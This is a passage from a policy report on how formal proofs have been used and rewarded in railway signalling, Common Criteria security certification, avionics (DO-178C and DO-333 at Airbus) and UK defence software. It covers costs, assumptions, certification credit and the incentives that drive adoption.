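| Brakes | A minimum braking force on level track, even with the worst brake failures and slippery rails. Engineers adjust it for gradients, the energy in spinning axles and the delay before the brakes take hold. |
| Wheels | Two axles carry rotation sensors, and they never both slip without detection. |
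| Track | Gradients stay within the limits in the database, and the transponders that tell a train its position are where the database puts them. |
| Track circuits | They never report occupied track as free. |
| Switches and signals | No switch moves inside a locked zone, and signals clear only into locked zones. |
| Drivers | After restarting a failed train by hand, they proceed by sight to the next signal. |
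| Radio | Nobody forges messages. |

This is a formal world model in the sense used throughout this report, and it had a paying user. It also models people, but only trained drivers who follow a procedure.

Sabatier and Burdy spent half the effort working out with the designers why the system is safe and which assumptions that depends on. This work consisted largely of conversations with people who knew how wheels slip and what drivers do, with about four hours of conference calls every two weeks. Writing the B models and proving them took a third of the effort, and documents and proofreading took the remaining sixth. Better automated provers would mainly reduce the effort spent on the models and proofs.

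The main product was a "book of assumptions" in plain English. It lists who can confirm each assumption and how to derive a check on the real equipment. The operator can go through the book again after changing a train or a signal, and so has a reason to keep the model up to date.

The assumptions also bring back the problem of tiny probabilities. Sabatier and Burdy point out that if the theorem may fail no more than 10⁻⁹ times per hour, then each assumption must fail at least as rarely. The failure rates also add up, so a hundred assumptions that could each fail separately would need to average about 10⁻¹¹ failures per hour. Nobody can test for that, so engineers have to argue from physics and from the design of the equipment. For instance, one of the two axles with sensors has brakes but no motor, and the other has neither, so they are unlikely to slip at the same time. The proof shows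 which of these arguments the railway depends on, but engineers still have to make them.

### Why a railway would pay

New York City Transit had a good reason to pay for the first model because it would also own the second project. It next commissioned ClearSy to prove the safety of any control system that complied with its common interface rules, whoever supplied it. Since ClearSy could not know each supplier's internal design, it wrote down the properties that each part would have to guarantee. ClearSy says this proof took less than half the work of the Flushing line proof because it could reuse the models. If a warehouse-robot maker paid for the first model, much of that saving would go to its competitors.

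Reuse of the model then brought in another kind of user, the safety assessor. ClearSy's *New York City Metro* (2020) reports that Battelle, the independent safety assessor for the Flushing and Culver lines, hired ClearSy for the Culver project. Battelle had already seen the model at work and apparently found it worth paying for again. In France, SNCF and RATP also ordered proofs of whole systems. These are all very large organisations that buy equipment for decades and answer to the public when trains collide. In a market of thousands of small buyers, probably no buyer would have commissioned the first proof.

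A metro is also an unusually closed environment. The track map is fixed, the fleet is known, and no train can appear unexpectedly in the middle of a line. If an assumption turns out to be false, the operator can often make it true by moving a track circuit or changing a driving procedure. Few companies that deploy a product in public have nearly this much control over their surroundings. A train also has a clear safe state, because once it has stopped inside its zone it can't hit anything. The warehouse robot has one too, but a medical adviser doesn't, since withholding advice can also harm the patient.

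Even under these conditions the benefits were hard to see. Sabatier and Burdy call safety a performance "that does not show up in tests". Passengers notice shorter gaps between trains, but a few years without an accident are almost no evidence that a system meets a target of 114,000 years between collisions. Some buyers may see savings sooner. Prover, a company that sells verification tools for railway signalling, claims that formal verification can cut on-site testing time by up to half, according to ter Beek and colleagues. That is a vendor's best case, but a saving in testing would appeal even to an operator with no other interest in proof.

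The standards created less of this demand than one might expect. EN 50128 recommends formal methods mainly for software, so a developer could have followed the recommendation fully without modelling the train's brakes, and assessors had to decide for themselves how much weight to give a proof about trains and track. Sabatier and Burdy present their proof as one part of a safety assessment that also includes process audits and failure analysis.

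The proof that New York City Transit bought also covered only some of the ways people could get hurt. Its two theorems cover collisions, derailments at switches that are unlocked or wrongly set, and excessive speed. They leave out fire, smoke, electrocution and assault, as well as the software code, which was outside the project. Sabatier and Burdy wonder whether a proof covering every way a passenger could be injured would be too broad. They were asking about a railway, where engineers already knew the mass of the axles and the slope of every stretch of track.

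## Why do so few products reach the proof level of the Common Criteria?

Railway standards let developers avoid formal proof even at SIL 4, but the Common Criteria scheme for IT security requires formal models and proofs for an EAL7 certificate. Hardly any developer is required to get one, so the number of certificates is a rough measure of how willing developers are to produce formal proofs voluntarily.

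### Who examines a product, and against what

A developer starts by writing a security target, a document that describes the product, the threats it faces and its security functions. Most developers base it on a protection profile, a template for a type of product such as smart cards or printers. An independent laboratory checks the product against the security target, and a national certification body reviews the findings and decides whether to issue a certificate. An evaluation costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and takes months or even years, according to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023).

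A device with one simple security function can reach a higher EAL than an operating system with hundreds, because the EAL does not measure how much the product protects.

A data diode, which lets data into a protected network and lets nothing out, shows how the levels differ. At EAL4, its maker describes in ordinary language what happens at each connector and how the parts inside produce that behaviour. The laboratory reads the descriptions, examines the implementation, runs tests and tries to break in. EAL5 requires semi-formal descriptions, written in a restricted notation with defined meanings. EAL6 adds a formal model of the security policy. For the diode, the model might list the possible states and define a state as insecure if anything from the protected network has got out. The maker would then prove that no sequence of operations leads to an insecure state.

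At EAL7, the maker must also formally specify what happens at the connectors and write a formal version of the high-level design. It then has to prove that these descriptions correspond, so that what it has proved about the policy also holds for the design.

| Level | Security policy model | Specification of outside behaviour | Design | Listed products, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL4 | none | informal | informal | 373 |
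| EAL5 | none | semi-formal | semi-formal | 353 |
| EAL6 | formal | semi-formal | semi-formal | 171 |
| EAL7 | formal | semi-formal and formal | semi-formal, with a formal high-level version | 5 |

Even at EAL7, the developer has to map the design to the code or circuitry but does not have to prove that they match. The laboratory confirms all of the developer's test results instead of a selection. Janovsky and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found it odd to formally verify a specification but not the implementation.

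These requirements come from Common Criteria's *CC:2022* (2022), which says that EAL7 is currently practical only for products with "tightly focused security functionality". The scheme stopped accepting most new evaluations under the previous edition in June 2024, according to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024). ISO and IEC also publish the criteria as an international standard. The April 2026 edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), keeps all seven levels and describes its main changes as updated terminology and corrected mistakes.

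Earlier editions of the Common Criteria did not clearly specify how much of a product the formal model had to cover. DCSSI's *Target of evaluation's security policies formal modelling* (2008) explains how France's certification body dealt with this. The laboratory drew up an ideal list of properties and compared it with those the developer had modelled. It also reran the proofs with the developer's tools and checked that the assumptions were consistent, because a tool can prove anything from contradictory assumptions. If the laboratory found the model too narrow, the certification body could overrule the laboratory. It could consider the developer's return on investment when doing so, if the developer committed to a stronger process in future evaluations. A developer could therefore bargain over a proof requirement on grounds of cost, at least in France.

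### The five products

In July 2025, Common Criteria's *Certified Products List* contained 1,786 products. Five of them (0.28%) were at EAL7 or EAL7+, and 171 (9.6%) were at EAL6 or EAL6+. The plus means that the developer also met some requirements from outside the level. Of the 382 products that the national schemes certified in 2024, 49 were at EAL6 and one was at EAL7, according to *CC Statistics 2024* by the laboratory jtsec. The *Certified Products List* has no EAL7 product dated 2024, but jtsec also searched the national bodies' websites, which may explain the difference.

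The number of products certified at EAL7 may have since fallen below five. Certificates normally last five years, and two of the products received theirs in 2020 and April 2021, so those two certificates should have expired unless they were extended.

Both EAL7+ products are data diodes, the Fort Fox from the Dutch company Fox-IT and a diode from Arbit Cyber Defence Systems. They are about as simple as a security product can be. The French scheme certified the three products that reached only EAL7.

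One of those three is probably ProvenCore, a small operating system from the French company ProvenRun. It can serve as a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a device that handles secrets such as encryption keys separately from the main operating system. ProvenRun says that ProvenCore was the first operating system of any kind to reach EAL7. It also says that its proofs go beyond what EAL7 requires, covering all the code on which the system's security depends, down to the code that the tools generate. The next most secure product of this type on the mobile market, according to ProvenRun, had reached only EAL2+. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but the last one suggests that phone makers were content to buy at EAL2+.

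In the late 2000s, the smart card maker Gemalto took a cheaper route by meeting only some of the EAL7 requirements for a card that runs Java Card, a version of Java for very small devices. One such card can hold small programs, called applets, from both a bank and a transport company. Gemalto's researchers used the proof assistant Coq to show that the card safely executes any applet that has passed a standard code check. According to Nguyen, who announced the result for the company, the card met all the EAL7 requirements for development, which cover the specifications, design and proofs. It did not reach EAL7 as a whole, which also covers testing and change management, among other things. Gemalto could still advertise the card as the first Java product certified with EAL7 components.

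### Cost, recognition and the American market

Cost surely explains part of the shortage. The proof of seL4, another small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. CC:2022 describes EAL4 as the highest level that a developer can probably afford for an existing product line, so anyone aiming higher has to plan for it from the start. A certificate also covers only one version of a product. That suits a diode, which may not change for years, far better than software with monthly updates.

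Data diodes offer a rough test of whether cost and difficulty are the whole explanation. Two makers have shown that proof is feasible for these devices, so if difficulty were the only obstacle, most of their competitors would probably have followed. But in June 2024, Common Criteria's *Certified Products* (2024) listed at least ten certificates at EAL4+ for diodes and similar one-way devices, and two more at EAL1 and EAL2. Customers apparently accept those levels, so the makers have little reason to pay for more.

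The Fort Fox itself holds one of the ten EAL4+ certificates, issued by Singapore's scheme. The rules on mutual recognition may explain why Fox-IT wanted it. Under the Common Criteria agreement, member countries recognise each other's certificates only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the product follows a protection profile that the members developed together. They treat any certificate at EAL3 or above without such a profile as EAL2, including the Fort Fox's EAL7+ certificate.

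This must weaken demand for high levels in general, but it can't explain the drop from 171 products at EAL6 to five at EAL7, because other countries recognize certificates at both levels only as EAL2.

American policy is a similarly limited explanation. None of the 181 US products on the July 2025 list has an assurance level, because the US scheme evaluates products against protection profiles that prescribe the tests for each type of product. Canada mostly does the same. This makes products of one type easier to compare, but it gives developers no credit for a proof. Still, excluding the US products raises the EAL7 share only from 0.28% to 0.31%. In France, which does use the levels, three of 421 products are at EAL7. The policy's indirect effect could be larger, since developers might have built more EAL7 products if they had expected the US government to pay extra for them.

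The remaining explanation is weak demand. If any law requires EAL7, it has had little visible effect on these figures. EAL7 also adds less for a worried buyer than its position at the top of the scale suggests. EAL6 and EAL7 both require the laboratory to find that the product resists attackers with what the scheme calls high attack potential. Developers can add the same analysis to an EAL4 evaluation, and many do. EAL7 mostly adds more formal evidence about the design, which a buyer has to understand to value.

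### Why smart cards stop one step below

Demand just below EAL7 comes overwhelmingly from the chip and smart card industry. Chips, smart cards and related devices account for 712 of the 1,786 listed products. A group of European certification bodies publishes shared guidance as the Joint Interpretation Library. Its *ADV_SPM.1 interpretation for CC:2022 transition* (2024) states that security chips and Java Card platforms account for almost all EAL6 and EAL7 certificates of the past 20 years.

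The protection profiles for these products require only EAL4+, so chip makers must have other reasons to seek EAL6. One likely reason is that others can reuse a chip's certificate. A software company reuses it when certifying a card platform that runs on the chip, and a passport office or bank can reuse both certificates. Spain's electronic passport, for example, received an EAL4+ certificate in April 2024. Because so many products use the same chip, its maker can spread the cost of a formal model across millions of cards. An EAL6+ certificate also helps a maker sell its chip when a rival's chip already has one. European countries also recognised each other's higher-level smart-card certificates under their own agreement, SOG-IS. A diode maker has a smaller market and fewer of these advantages.

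Another reason is that attackers can buy a bank card or steal a passport and examine it in a laboratory for as long as they like, and the issuer cannot easily repair a hardware flaw once millions of cards are in use. Extra assurance before sale is therefore worth more to the maker of such a product than to a software company that can send out an update the next day.

The formal model at EAL6 can also be much smaller than a formal specification of the whole product. The European guidance lets a chip maker model only the parts that control access to memory and load new code, if the chip has them. For a Java Card platform, the minimum is the firewall that stops one applet from reading or changing another's data.

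CC:2022 would have made the required formal model much larger. The certification bodies read the new edition as requiring a model of all of a product's security functions, although its summary of EAL6 still refers to "select" policies. They wrote that a complete model of a complex product can be very demanding to build, prove and evaluate, so they allowed partial models for the time being. In December 2025 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adopted the same concession for the EU's certification scheme in *Formal methods*.

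The authorities gave way for an understandable reason. The chip profiles require only EAL4+, so a developer who found the full model too expensive could drop to EAL5 and supply no formal model. If an optional proof level becomes much harder to meet, some developers will stop using it. A mandate would remove that option, but it would also give the same companies more reason to argue about how much the model must cover.

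### Earlier attempts to create a market

The US Department of Defense had tried a proof level long before CC:2022. Its 1983 criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book, graded systems from D up to A1. A system in class A1 had essentially the same security features as one in the class below, B3, but its developer had to provide more evidence. The developer had to write a formal model of the security policy and a formal top-level specification, and show that the two were consistent. The developer could still argue informally that the code matched the specification, as is also allowed at EAL7. Honeywell's SCOMP reached A1 in the mid-1980s, and only a handful of systems ever did.

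Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, spent much of the 1980s developing a VAX security kernel that it hoped would qualify. The kernel let several operating systems run on one machine, each handling information of a different classification, and controlled what passed between them. It ran well enough that its developers did much of their own work on it. Digital cancelled it in 1990, after customers had begun trials. Its builders later pointed to a shortage of committed buyers, export controls that restricted sales abroad, and missing features such as Ethernet support.

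These reasons have little to do with the quality of the proofs. The Orange Book defined the A1 grade but didn't require any particular agency to buy an A1 system. The government wanted such systems, but it also limited the foreign market that might have helped pay for them. The years of work on assurance may also have made the missing network connection a bigger problem, because customers' expectations changed while the developers finished their evidence.

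About a decade later, the Tokeneer project removed most of the usual doubts about quality and cost. The US National Security Agency (NSA) asked Thomas's company, Praxis, to show that formal methods were practical by building an experimental system to control entry to a secure enclave. Jones and Thomas report that the NSA could find no faults in the software. The agency said the team was the most productive it had ever seen, and Praxis trained two NSA interns to extend the system. Yet the project led to no sales of Praxis's SPARK tools and no further work for the NSA. The agency later allowed Praxis to publish everything, including the proofs, so Tokeneer has probably been more useful to other researchers than to the NSA.

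Jones and Thomas say more generally that customers were nervous about formal methods, and that these projects need considerable work before any benefit appears. The NSA had paid for a demonstration, and its success didn't commit the NSA or anyone else to buying the next system in the same way. ARIA's programme began with the idea that working examples will persuade authorities to ask for proof, and this case is discouraging for that idea. But it is only one case, from a time when proof took far more human effort than it does now.

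### What the models leave out

More EAL7 certificates would not necessarily mean more models of the outside world, because the formal model describes the product and what an attacker might do to it. For the card firewall, an attacker's applet may try any permitted operation in any order, so nobody needs to model who the attackers are, what they want or how many exist.

The proof relies on assumptions about everything outside the product. Under the French guidance, developers must justify these assumptions but don't have to prove them. The security target can simply list them as objectives for the environment, which the customer has to meet. A diode's proof might assume that nobody runs a second cable around the device, and Gemalto's proof covers only applets that have passed the code check. New York City Transit could send engineers to confirm that a track circuit was where the model showed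 it, but a card maker can do little more than write in the manual that the card's issuer must check applets before loading them.

Customers sometimes miss how much these assumptions exclude. Janovsky and colleagues describe an analysis of a version of Windows certified at EAL4. The evaluation had assumed that the computer's users were well managed and not hostile, which can't be assumed of people on the internet. EAL4 requires no proof, but a proof based on the same assumptions would have been just as irrelevant to most Windows users.

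Attackers can also exploit physical effects that a formal model leaves out. Janovsky and colleagues list several serious flaws in products with high assurance levels. Two of them, Minerva and TPM-Fail, let attackers recover private keys by measuring how long a device took to compute signatures. A model that records only which applet may read which part of memory does not include time, so a proof about it would hold even while the device leaked its key. Another flaw on their list, ROCA, came from a faulty method of generating keys. A model limited to memory access and code loading, the minimum that European authorities now accept for chips, would not have revealed that flaw either.

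Developers could add timing or key generation to their models, and the laboratory's attack tests are partly meant to catch what the models omit. But moving from EAL6 to EAL7 does not require a better account of the product's surroundings. In March 2026, a forum for the scheme's users listed a new ISO project to extend the Common Criteria to AI functionality (CCUF, 2026). If the extension keeps the present structure, the developer of an AI assistant might one day prove that the assistant never opens a file without permission, but only list assumptions about what people do with its answers.

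## What happened when aviation let proof replace some tests?

Under the Common Criteria, a proof can earn a higher grade, but the developer must still run all the tests. Aviation's main software standard gives certification credit for a proof in place of some tests, and the savings can cover the proof's cost. The standard doesn't require proof, yet Airbus has made it the normal way of checking its new in-house avionics software. There is much less evidence that other companies have done the same.

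### What the tests have to show

Aviation authorities in Europe and North America judge airborne software against DO-178C, which dates from 2011. Engineers first work out what could happen to the aircraft if the software failed, and this determines the software's level. Each level has a list of objectives that the applicant must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Parts of the code that tests must exercise |
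|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | every condition within every decision |
| B | hazardous | 69 | every decision |
| C | major | 62 | every statement |
| D | minor | 26 | no set amount |
| E | none | 0 | no set amount |

Many objectives concern the links between successive descriptions of the software. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* explains that high-level requirements define how the complete software should behave, while low-level requirements define how its parts should behave. At Airbus, a low-level requirement typically describes a single function written in the programming language C. At levels A to C, the applicant must show that the finished program meets both kinds of requirement for normal and abnormal inputs.

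The rule for level A requires that, for every condition in a decision, a pair of tests show that changing that condition alone changes the outcome. Suppose a warning sounds only if an aircraft is low, is descending and has its wheels up. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough: one in which all three are true, and three in which only one is false, a different one each time.

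*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development. It also reports that nobody had died because of wrongly implemented software requirements since DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, came out in 1992. The industry therefore had a stronger financial reason than safety reason to look for an alternative to testing, although its engineers also doubted that testing could keep up with growing complexity. A function with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ possible cases, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second.

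### What an applicant must show instead

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, allows an applicant to use formal analysis for a few objectives or as "the primary source of evidence" for many. A small example from Airbus illustrates what this involves. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, in *Formalise to automate*, describe a routine that reports whether the hardware has finished moving a block of data. It reads a hardware register in which one bit means "busy" and another means "error". Its formal requirement, called a contract, says that the routine must read the register exactly once and then do one of three things:

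- If the busy bit is set, it returns "busy".
- If only the error bit is set, it returns "transfer error".
- If neither bit is set, it returns "OK".

The proof tool starts from the result the contract specifies and works backwards through the code to find the conditions under which the code produces it. A theorem prover then checks that those conditions always hold. A tester could test all four combinations of the two bits, but the proof also shows that none of the other thirty bits can affect the answer.

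The notation must have a mathematically defined meaning, which is why the contract refers to particular bits and not to "a failed transfer". The method must also be sound, meaning it never reports a property as proved when the program could violate it. False alarms are acceptable, although too many make a tool useless. The applicant must also identify and justify every assumption behind the proof.

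A proof cannot reveal that a requirement is missing, so DO-333 replaces test coverage measurement with other checks. The applicant must show that the requirements specify an output for every input. If an engineer had forgotten the third case in the contract, the proofs of the other two would still succeed, but a tool could detect the gap. The tool could not detect a missing requirement that nobody had thought of, such as raising an alarm when a transfer takes too long. The applicant must also show that no output depends on data it shouldn't, and must look for code that serves no requirement. The applicant must do this last check by review or non-formal analysis.

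The proof tool itself needs approval, called qualification. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues) describes how this worked under DO-178B. The applicant ran the tool on representative cases and checked that it gave the expected results, so confidence in the proofs rested partly on tests of the prover. The qualification covered only particular settings and a particular kind of computer, so Airbus later built software that automatically reruns the qualification tests whenever either changes.

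Most of these proofs are about source code, but aircraft run the machine code that a compiler produces from it. The applicant must therefore show that what was proved about the source code also holds for the machine code. Airbus at first analysed the compiler's output. It later adopted CompCert, a compiler mathematically proved to produce machine code that behaves as the source code specifies.

Tests on the real hardware remain compulsory, because a proof about a program cannot reveal a faulty circuit board. Souyris and colleagues give a reason to keep some of the other tests too. Airbus usually develops new flight-control hardware and software together, so software tests also expose hardware defects early. A company that replaced every test it was allowed to might discover those defects later, when they cost more to fix.

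### Airbus switches to unit proof

Airbus received credit for proofs long before DO-333 existed. Under DO-178B it had to present them as an alternative method of compliance, and Moy and Ledinot report that it worked with the certification authorities to get them approved. Airbus used Caveat, a tool from the French public research organisation CEA, to replace unit tests, which check one function at a time, with what it called unit proof. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) describes how Airbus introduced unit proof for one critical application on the A380 while leaving most of the development process unchanged. Airbus later used it for parts of the critical software on the A400M and A350.

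In 2018, Brahmi and colleagues described a more ambitious plan to redesign the whole process around formal contracts. Airbus had found that proof saved less than it should when engineers wrote their designs informally and someone had to prepare the input for each tool by hand. With a formal contract, software can generate the setup for either a proof or a test, and engineers can choose between them for each function.

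The best figures come from the slides *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2020). After two years, about 60 developers had used the process on three new products. They had proved 98.5% of 3,315 C functions and tested the rest. Only 10% of the functions needed a person to write a loop invariant, and 2.3% needed a person's help to finish a proof. Another 230 routines were in assembly language, which the proof tool cannot handle. The slides list these as 0.65% of the total, but the counts give 6.5%. Airbus had therefore proved about 92% of all the routines.

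The savings are less certain. Airbus set out to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. In 2018 Brahmi and colleagues said that it had not reached this target. They had no definite measurements but were confident of a 50% productivity gain. Correnson (2021), in *Les logiques de programmes à l’épreuve du réel*, attributes a figure of 30% to a later Airbus report. He works for CEA, which supplies the proof tool, and the gain is for a process that also changed how engineers write designs. Some saving seems likely, since Airbus has made the process compulsory for all new in-house avionics. Airbus imposed this requirement on itself, and the regulator only had to accept its plans.

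The slides also report that developers sometimes write the code before the contract. A contract written afterwards may just describe what the code already does, in which case the proof would succeed even if the code was wrong.

### How many others have followed?

Dassault Aviation, which makes Falcon business jets, tried using proof for a different purpose, to show that abnormal inputs could not push its flight-control software outside permitted ranges. Moy and Ledinot report that an automatic analysis proved about 85% of the necessary statements, and theorem provers handled the rest. Setting up the analysis took an expert about a month. Checking the same statements by hand took about a month for every release, so the company saved no time on the first release and about a person-month on each later one. The proofs mostly replaced human analysis rather than tests, because Dassault had found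 tests for this purpose costly and inconclusive.

Rockwell Collins, an American avionics maker, worked on formal methods for about twenty years. Its slides *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012) give three reasons for using them: lower cost, greater confidence and meeting certification objectives. Much of the published evidence on meeting certification objectives comes from research for NASA, not from certified products. In 2012, NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to show how an applicant might use DO-333. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* describes how Rockwell Collins applied three kinds of formal method to a flight guidance system, which calculates how an aircraft should pitch and roll to follow its planned path. The methods were theorem proving; model checking, which searches all the states a model can reach; and abstract interpretation, which calculates with ranges of values instead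 of individual ones. NASA says that the studies were not a complete certification effort and that more guidance would probably be needed.

NASA intended the studies to help certification authorities as well as applicants, which suggests that assessors also had something to learn. According to Military Embedded Systems, the computer scientist John Rushby had already written a thorough guide to formal methods for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1993, 18 years before DO-333.

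The best measure of uptake would be the number of applicants who have claimed credit, but companies have little reason to publish their certification evidence. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, from Rockwell Collins, says that makers of critical systems routinely use proprietary formal tools without publicising it, so public accounts may understate how many companies use proof. But much of that use may have earned no credit. A tool normally has to be qualified before its output can replace required evidence, and a company that only wants to find bugs can skip this step. Describing a study it began in 2014, NASA wrote that formal tools had "rarely undergone qualification". If so, few companies can have used them for credit as Airbus did.

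The FAA encouraged that study, which tested whether qualification was feasible. Contractors simulated the qualification of Java PathFinder, which analyses Java programs, and Kind 2, a model checker. NASA published the results so that applicants and authorities could use them. Publication should have made the next qualification cheaper, but the need for a public demonstration suggests that DO-333 had not led many suppliers to qualify such tools themselves.

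Training is a smaller obstacle for a large company. Airbus gives each developer a 12-day course, which comes to 720 working days for 60 people, or more than three person-years. The company can spread this cost over many products. A small supplier with one product might have to hire a specialist, pay for qualification and persuade an assessor who has never seen a proof.

### When is credit worth having?

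Dassault's experience suggests a simple rule. If F is the cost of setting up the proof, p the cost of repeating it for each release and t the cost of the work it replaces, then proof pays after n releases if

n(t − p) > F

At Dassault, setting up proof (F) and testing a release (t) each took about one person-month, and the proof work for each release (p) was close to zero, so proof saved work from the second release on. Credit leaves a company free to keep testing, so it leads companies to use proof only when somebody has already made F and p small enough. Under a mandate, a company has to do the setup work however large F is, unless it gives up the product.

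The value of credit also depends on t, which the authority largely controls. Unit proof is attractive at level A because DO-178C requires so many tests there. At level D, the standard requires no tests against low-level requirements, so a unit proof would replace nothing. An authority that requires little evidence therefore has little credit to offer, even if it welcomes proofs.

For a formal world model, F would include the effort of building the model. Suppose, for illustration, that a model of how people move through warehouses took 60 person-months to build and saved a robot maker two person-months of collision trials per release. One maker would need 30 releases to recover that effort, while ten makers sharing the model would need three each. Credit would make sharing worthwhile, but the missing-user problem would remain.

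The history of DO-333 fits this account, since formal methods were already in use and on sale before the rule made them easier to use. The group that drafted DO-333 included people from Airbus, Rockwell Collins, AdaCore and Praxis, all of which already used or sold formal methods. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a presentation about the group's work, lists existing investment by software suppliers and toolmakers among the reasons for the supplement.

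A toolmaker might object that, for everyone who comes later, acceptance has to come before investment. A company won't spend years developing a prover if assessors may reject its results, and an approval negotiated for one aircraft maker doesn't guarantee approval for the next. On this view, a published rule makes the investment possible by letting the toolmaker sell to the whole industry.

Caveat's history supports part of this argument. By 2010 the tool was becoming obsolete, but Airbus had working unit proofs and wanted to keep them. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017) describes how CEA and Airbus built a replacement based on Frama-C, a set of tools for analysing C programs. The old tool proved 96% of the required statements automatically, while the new one began at less than 50% in 2011. CEA assigned three engineers to the problem, and the new tool matched the old one's performance in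 2014. By 2017 CEA had a support contract with Airbus. Airbus seems unlikely to have waited so long if none of its proofs had replaced tests.

Caveat is weaker evidence that credit leads people to build tools. Correnson says it took a ten-year investment, made before any published rule guaranteed credit. The investors were a public research body and a large manufacturer, which could negotiate directly with the authorities. French public research funds also supported the language in which Frama-C users write contracts. Credit probably helped sustain and improve the supply of tools, but the first ones needed other funding.

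### What the proofs assume about the aircraft

Giving certification credit for proofs in place of unit tests created little demand for models of the physical world, because unit tests don't involve much of the world outside the program. The proofs that replaced them make only modest assumptions about it.

| Assumption | How engineers check it |
|---|---|
| Other parts of the program pass values within the agreed ranges | A separate tool analyses the whole program |
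| Sensor readings stay within stated limits | The applicant justifies the limits, or proves the software safe for wider ones |
| Each bit in a hardware register has the meaning in the data sheet | Engineers read the data sheet and test on real hardware |
| The compiler preserves the meaning of the source code | Engineers analyse the machine code or use a proved compiler |

The assumption about sensors is the closest to a world model. It can be as simple as a minimum and a maximum, but setting them requires knowing what the aircraft can do. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after software taken from Ariane 4 tried to fit a number related to horizontal speed into 16 bits. Engineers had left the conversion unprotected because the number could not get that large on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew a different path and gained horizontal speed much faster. A formal proof that assumed Ariane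 4's limits would have been correct but would not have prevented the loss.

Dassault reduced this risk by proving its software robust for wider input ranges than it expected in normal flight. This works when software can tolerate almost any input, but it doesn't show whether the software's response is right for the aircraft. Moy and Ledinot write that the errors found in service tend to be in the requirements, not the code, and that formal methods cannot ensure that the requirements properly capture the safety of the whole system. At Airbus, the high-level requirements remained informal, and engineers tested the assembled software against them.

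The most detailed model of a physical object in the Airbus work describes a computer chip. Airbus uses a tool called aiT, which includes a model of the processor and its memory controller, to calculate an upper limit on how long a task can take. This limit matters because a correct command that arrives late can still be dangerous, so the tool errs on the side of overestimating the time. Souyris and colleagues report that Airbus qualified the tool and used it to meet a DO-178B objective. A processor is much easier to model than a warehouse full of people. Its manufacturer documents how it should behave, every copy follows the same design, and a toolmaker can sell the same model to anyone who uses the chip.

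## What happened when authorities insisted on proof that suppliers were not ready to give?

Airbus could go back to testing whenever a proof became too expensive, but around 1990 some suppliers in Britain and Canada had less choice. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote formal proof into a procurement standard, and nuclear regulators in both countries would not rely on new reactor shutdown software until someone had analysed it mathematically. The suppliers eventually produced the evidence, but how much it cost depended heavily on whether they had known about the requirement before they wrote the software.

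### A standard that suppliers called unrealistic

Tierney (1991), in *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, traces the defence standard to work inside the UK Ministry of Defence in the early 1980s. The ministry released a draft in May 1989, and debate about it soon spread beyond defence. Tierney writes that people working on safety-critical software across the UK voiced their fears and hopes in that debate, largely because formal methods were integral to the standard's requirements.

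Under the draft, a supplier of safety-critical software had to write a formal specification and a formal design, then argue formally that the design met the specification and that the code met the design. Suppliers claimed that this was unrealistic with existing technology. Jones and Thomas report that several defence companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw the draft. The ministry issued it as an interim standard in 1991 anyway, and the full 1997 version kept the requirement for formal methods.

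The best-documented test of the suppliers' claim is SHOLIS, a system that advises crews on whether a helicopter can safely take off from or land on a naval ship. The ministry made the interim standard mandatory for the project, which began in 1993. In their 1999 paper *The Value of Verification*, King, Hammond and colleagues said they believed it was the first project completed under the 1991 version. Apparently, most of a decade passed before anyone completed a project under a standard meant for safety-critical defence software in general.

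The main contractor, PMES, gave all the application software to Praxis, which already used formal specifications in much of its work. Jones and Thomas call its way of using them "unusual if not unique". The mandate therefore sent work to a firm that already did most of what was required. Praxis would have written a formal specification for SHOLIS anyway, but the mandate led it to do proof as well, which it had not done on most of its earlier projects of this kind.

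### Proof against testing on SHOLIS

SHOLIS stores the conditions in which each type of helicopter may take off or land, compares them with readings from the ship's sensors, and raises an alarm when the readings go outside the limits. Praxis first described this behaviour in Z, a notation built on set theory. The engineers proved that each operation had a defined result in every situation where a user could use it. They also proved the main safety property, that the system warns the crew when, and only when, readings are outside the limits. The "only when" matters because a false alarm could prevent a helicopter from landing when it needs to. The engineers wrote about 150 proofs, largely by hand, over some 500 pages.

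They then wrote the program in SPARK, whose tools generated about 9,000 statements to prove. Roughly 3,100 of these concerned whether the code matched its specification and preserved the safety properties. The other 5,900 concerned errors that would stop the program, such as dividing by zero. The tools proved 6,800 statements automatically, and engineers guided the proofs of nearly all the rest.

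The whole project took 19 person-years, and the team recorded when it found each fault. The percentages below come from King and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Phase | Faults found | Effort | Faults per day of work, compared with unit testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the Z specification | 16% | 2.5% | 10 times as many |
| System validation testing | 21.5% | 9.5% | 3.5 times |
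| Proof about the code | 5.5% | 4% | 2 times |
| Integration testing | 1% | 1% | 1.5 times |
| Unit testing | 16% | 25% | the same |
| Acceptance testing | 0.5% | 1.5% | half |

The table somewhat overstates how effective the Z proofs were, because they came first, when the most faults were left to find. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, gives a fairer comparison. Two engineers proved properties of the specification while an independent team, with similar effort, used the same document to write about 300 pages of test cases. Both teams had already formally reviewed the specification. The provers found 50 more faults in it, and the test writers found four.

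Some of those 50 faults came to light without any proof failing. In six cases an operation was well defined but did the wrong thing, and the engineer noticed because writing the proof meant working out exactly what the specification said. This depended on a person reading closely, so a regulator that accepted proofs written by an AI system and checked by a machine, as some advocates now hope, would need another way to find such faults.

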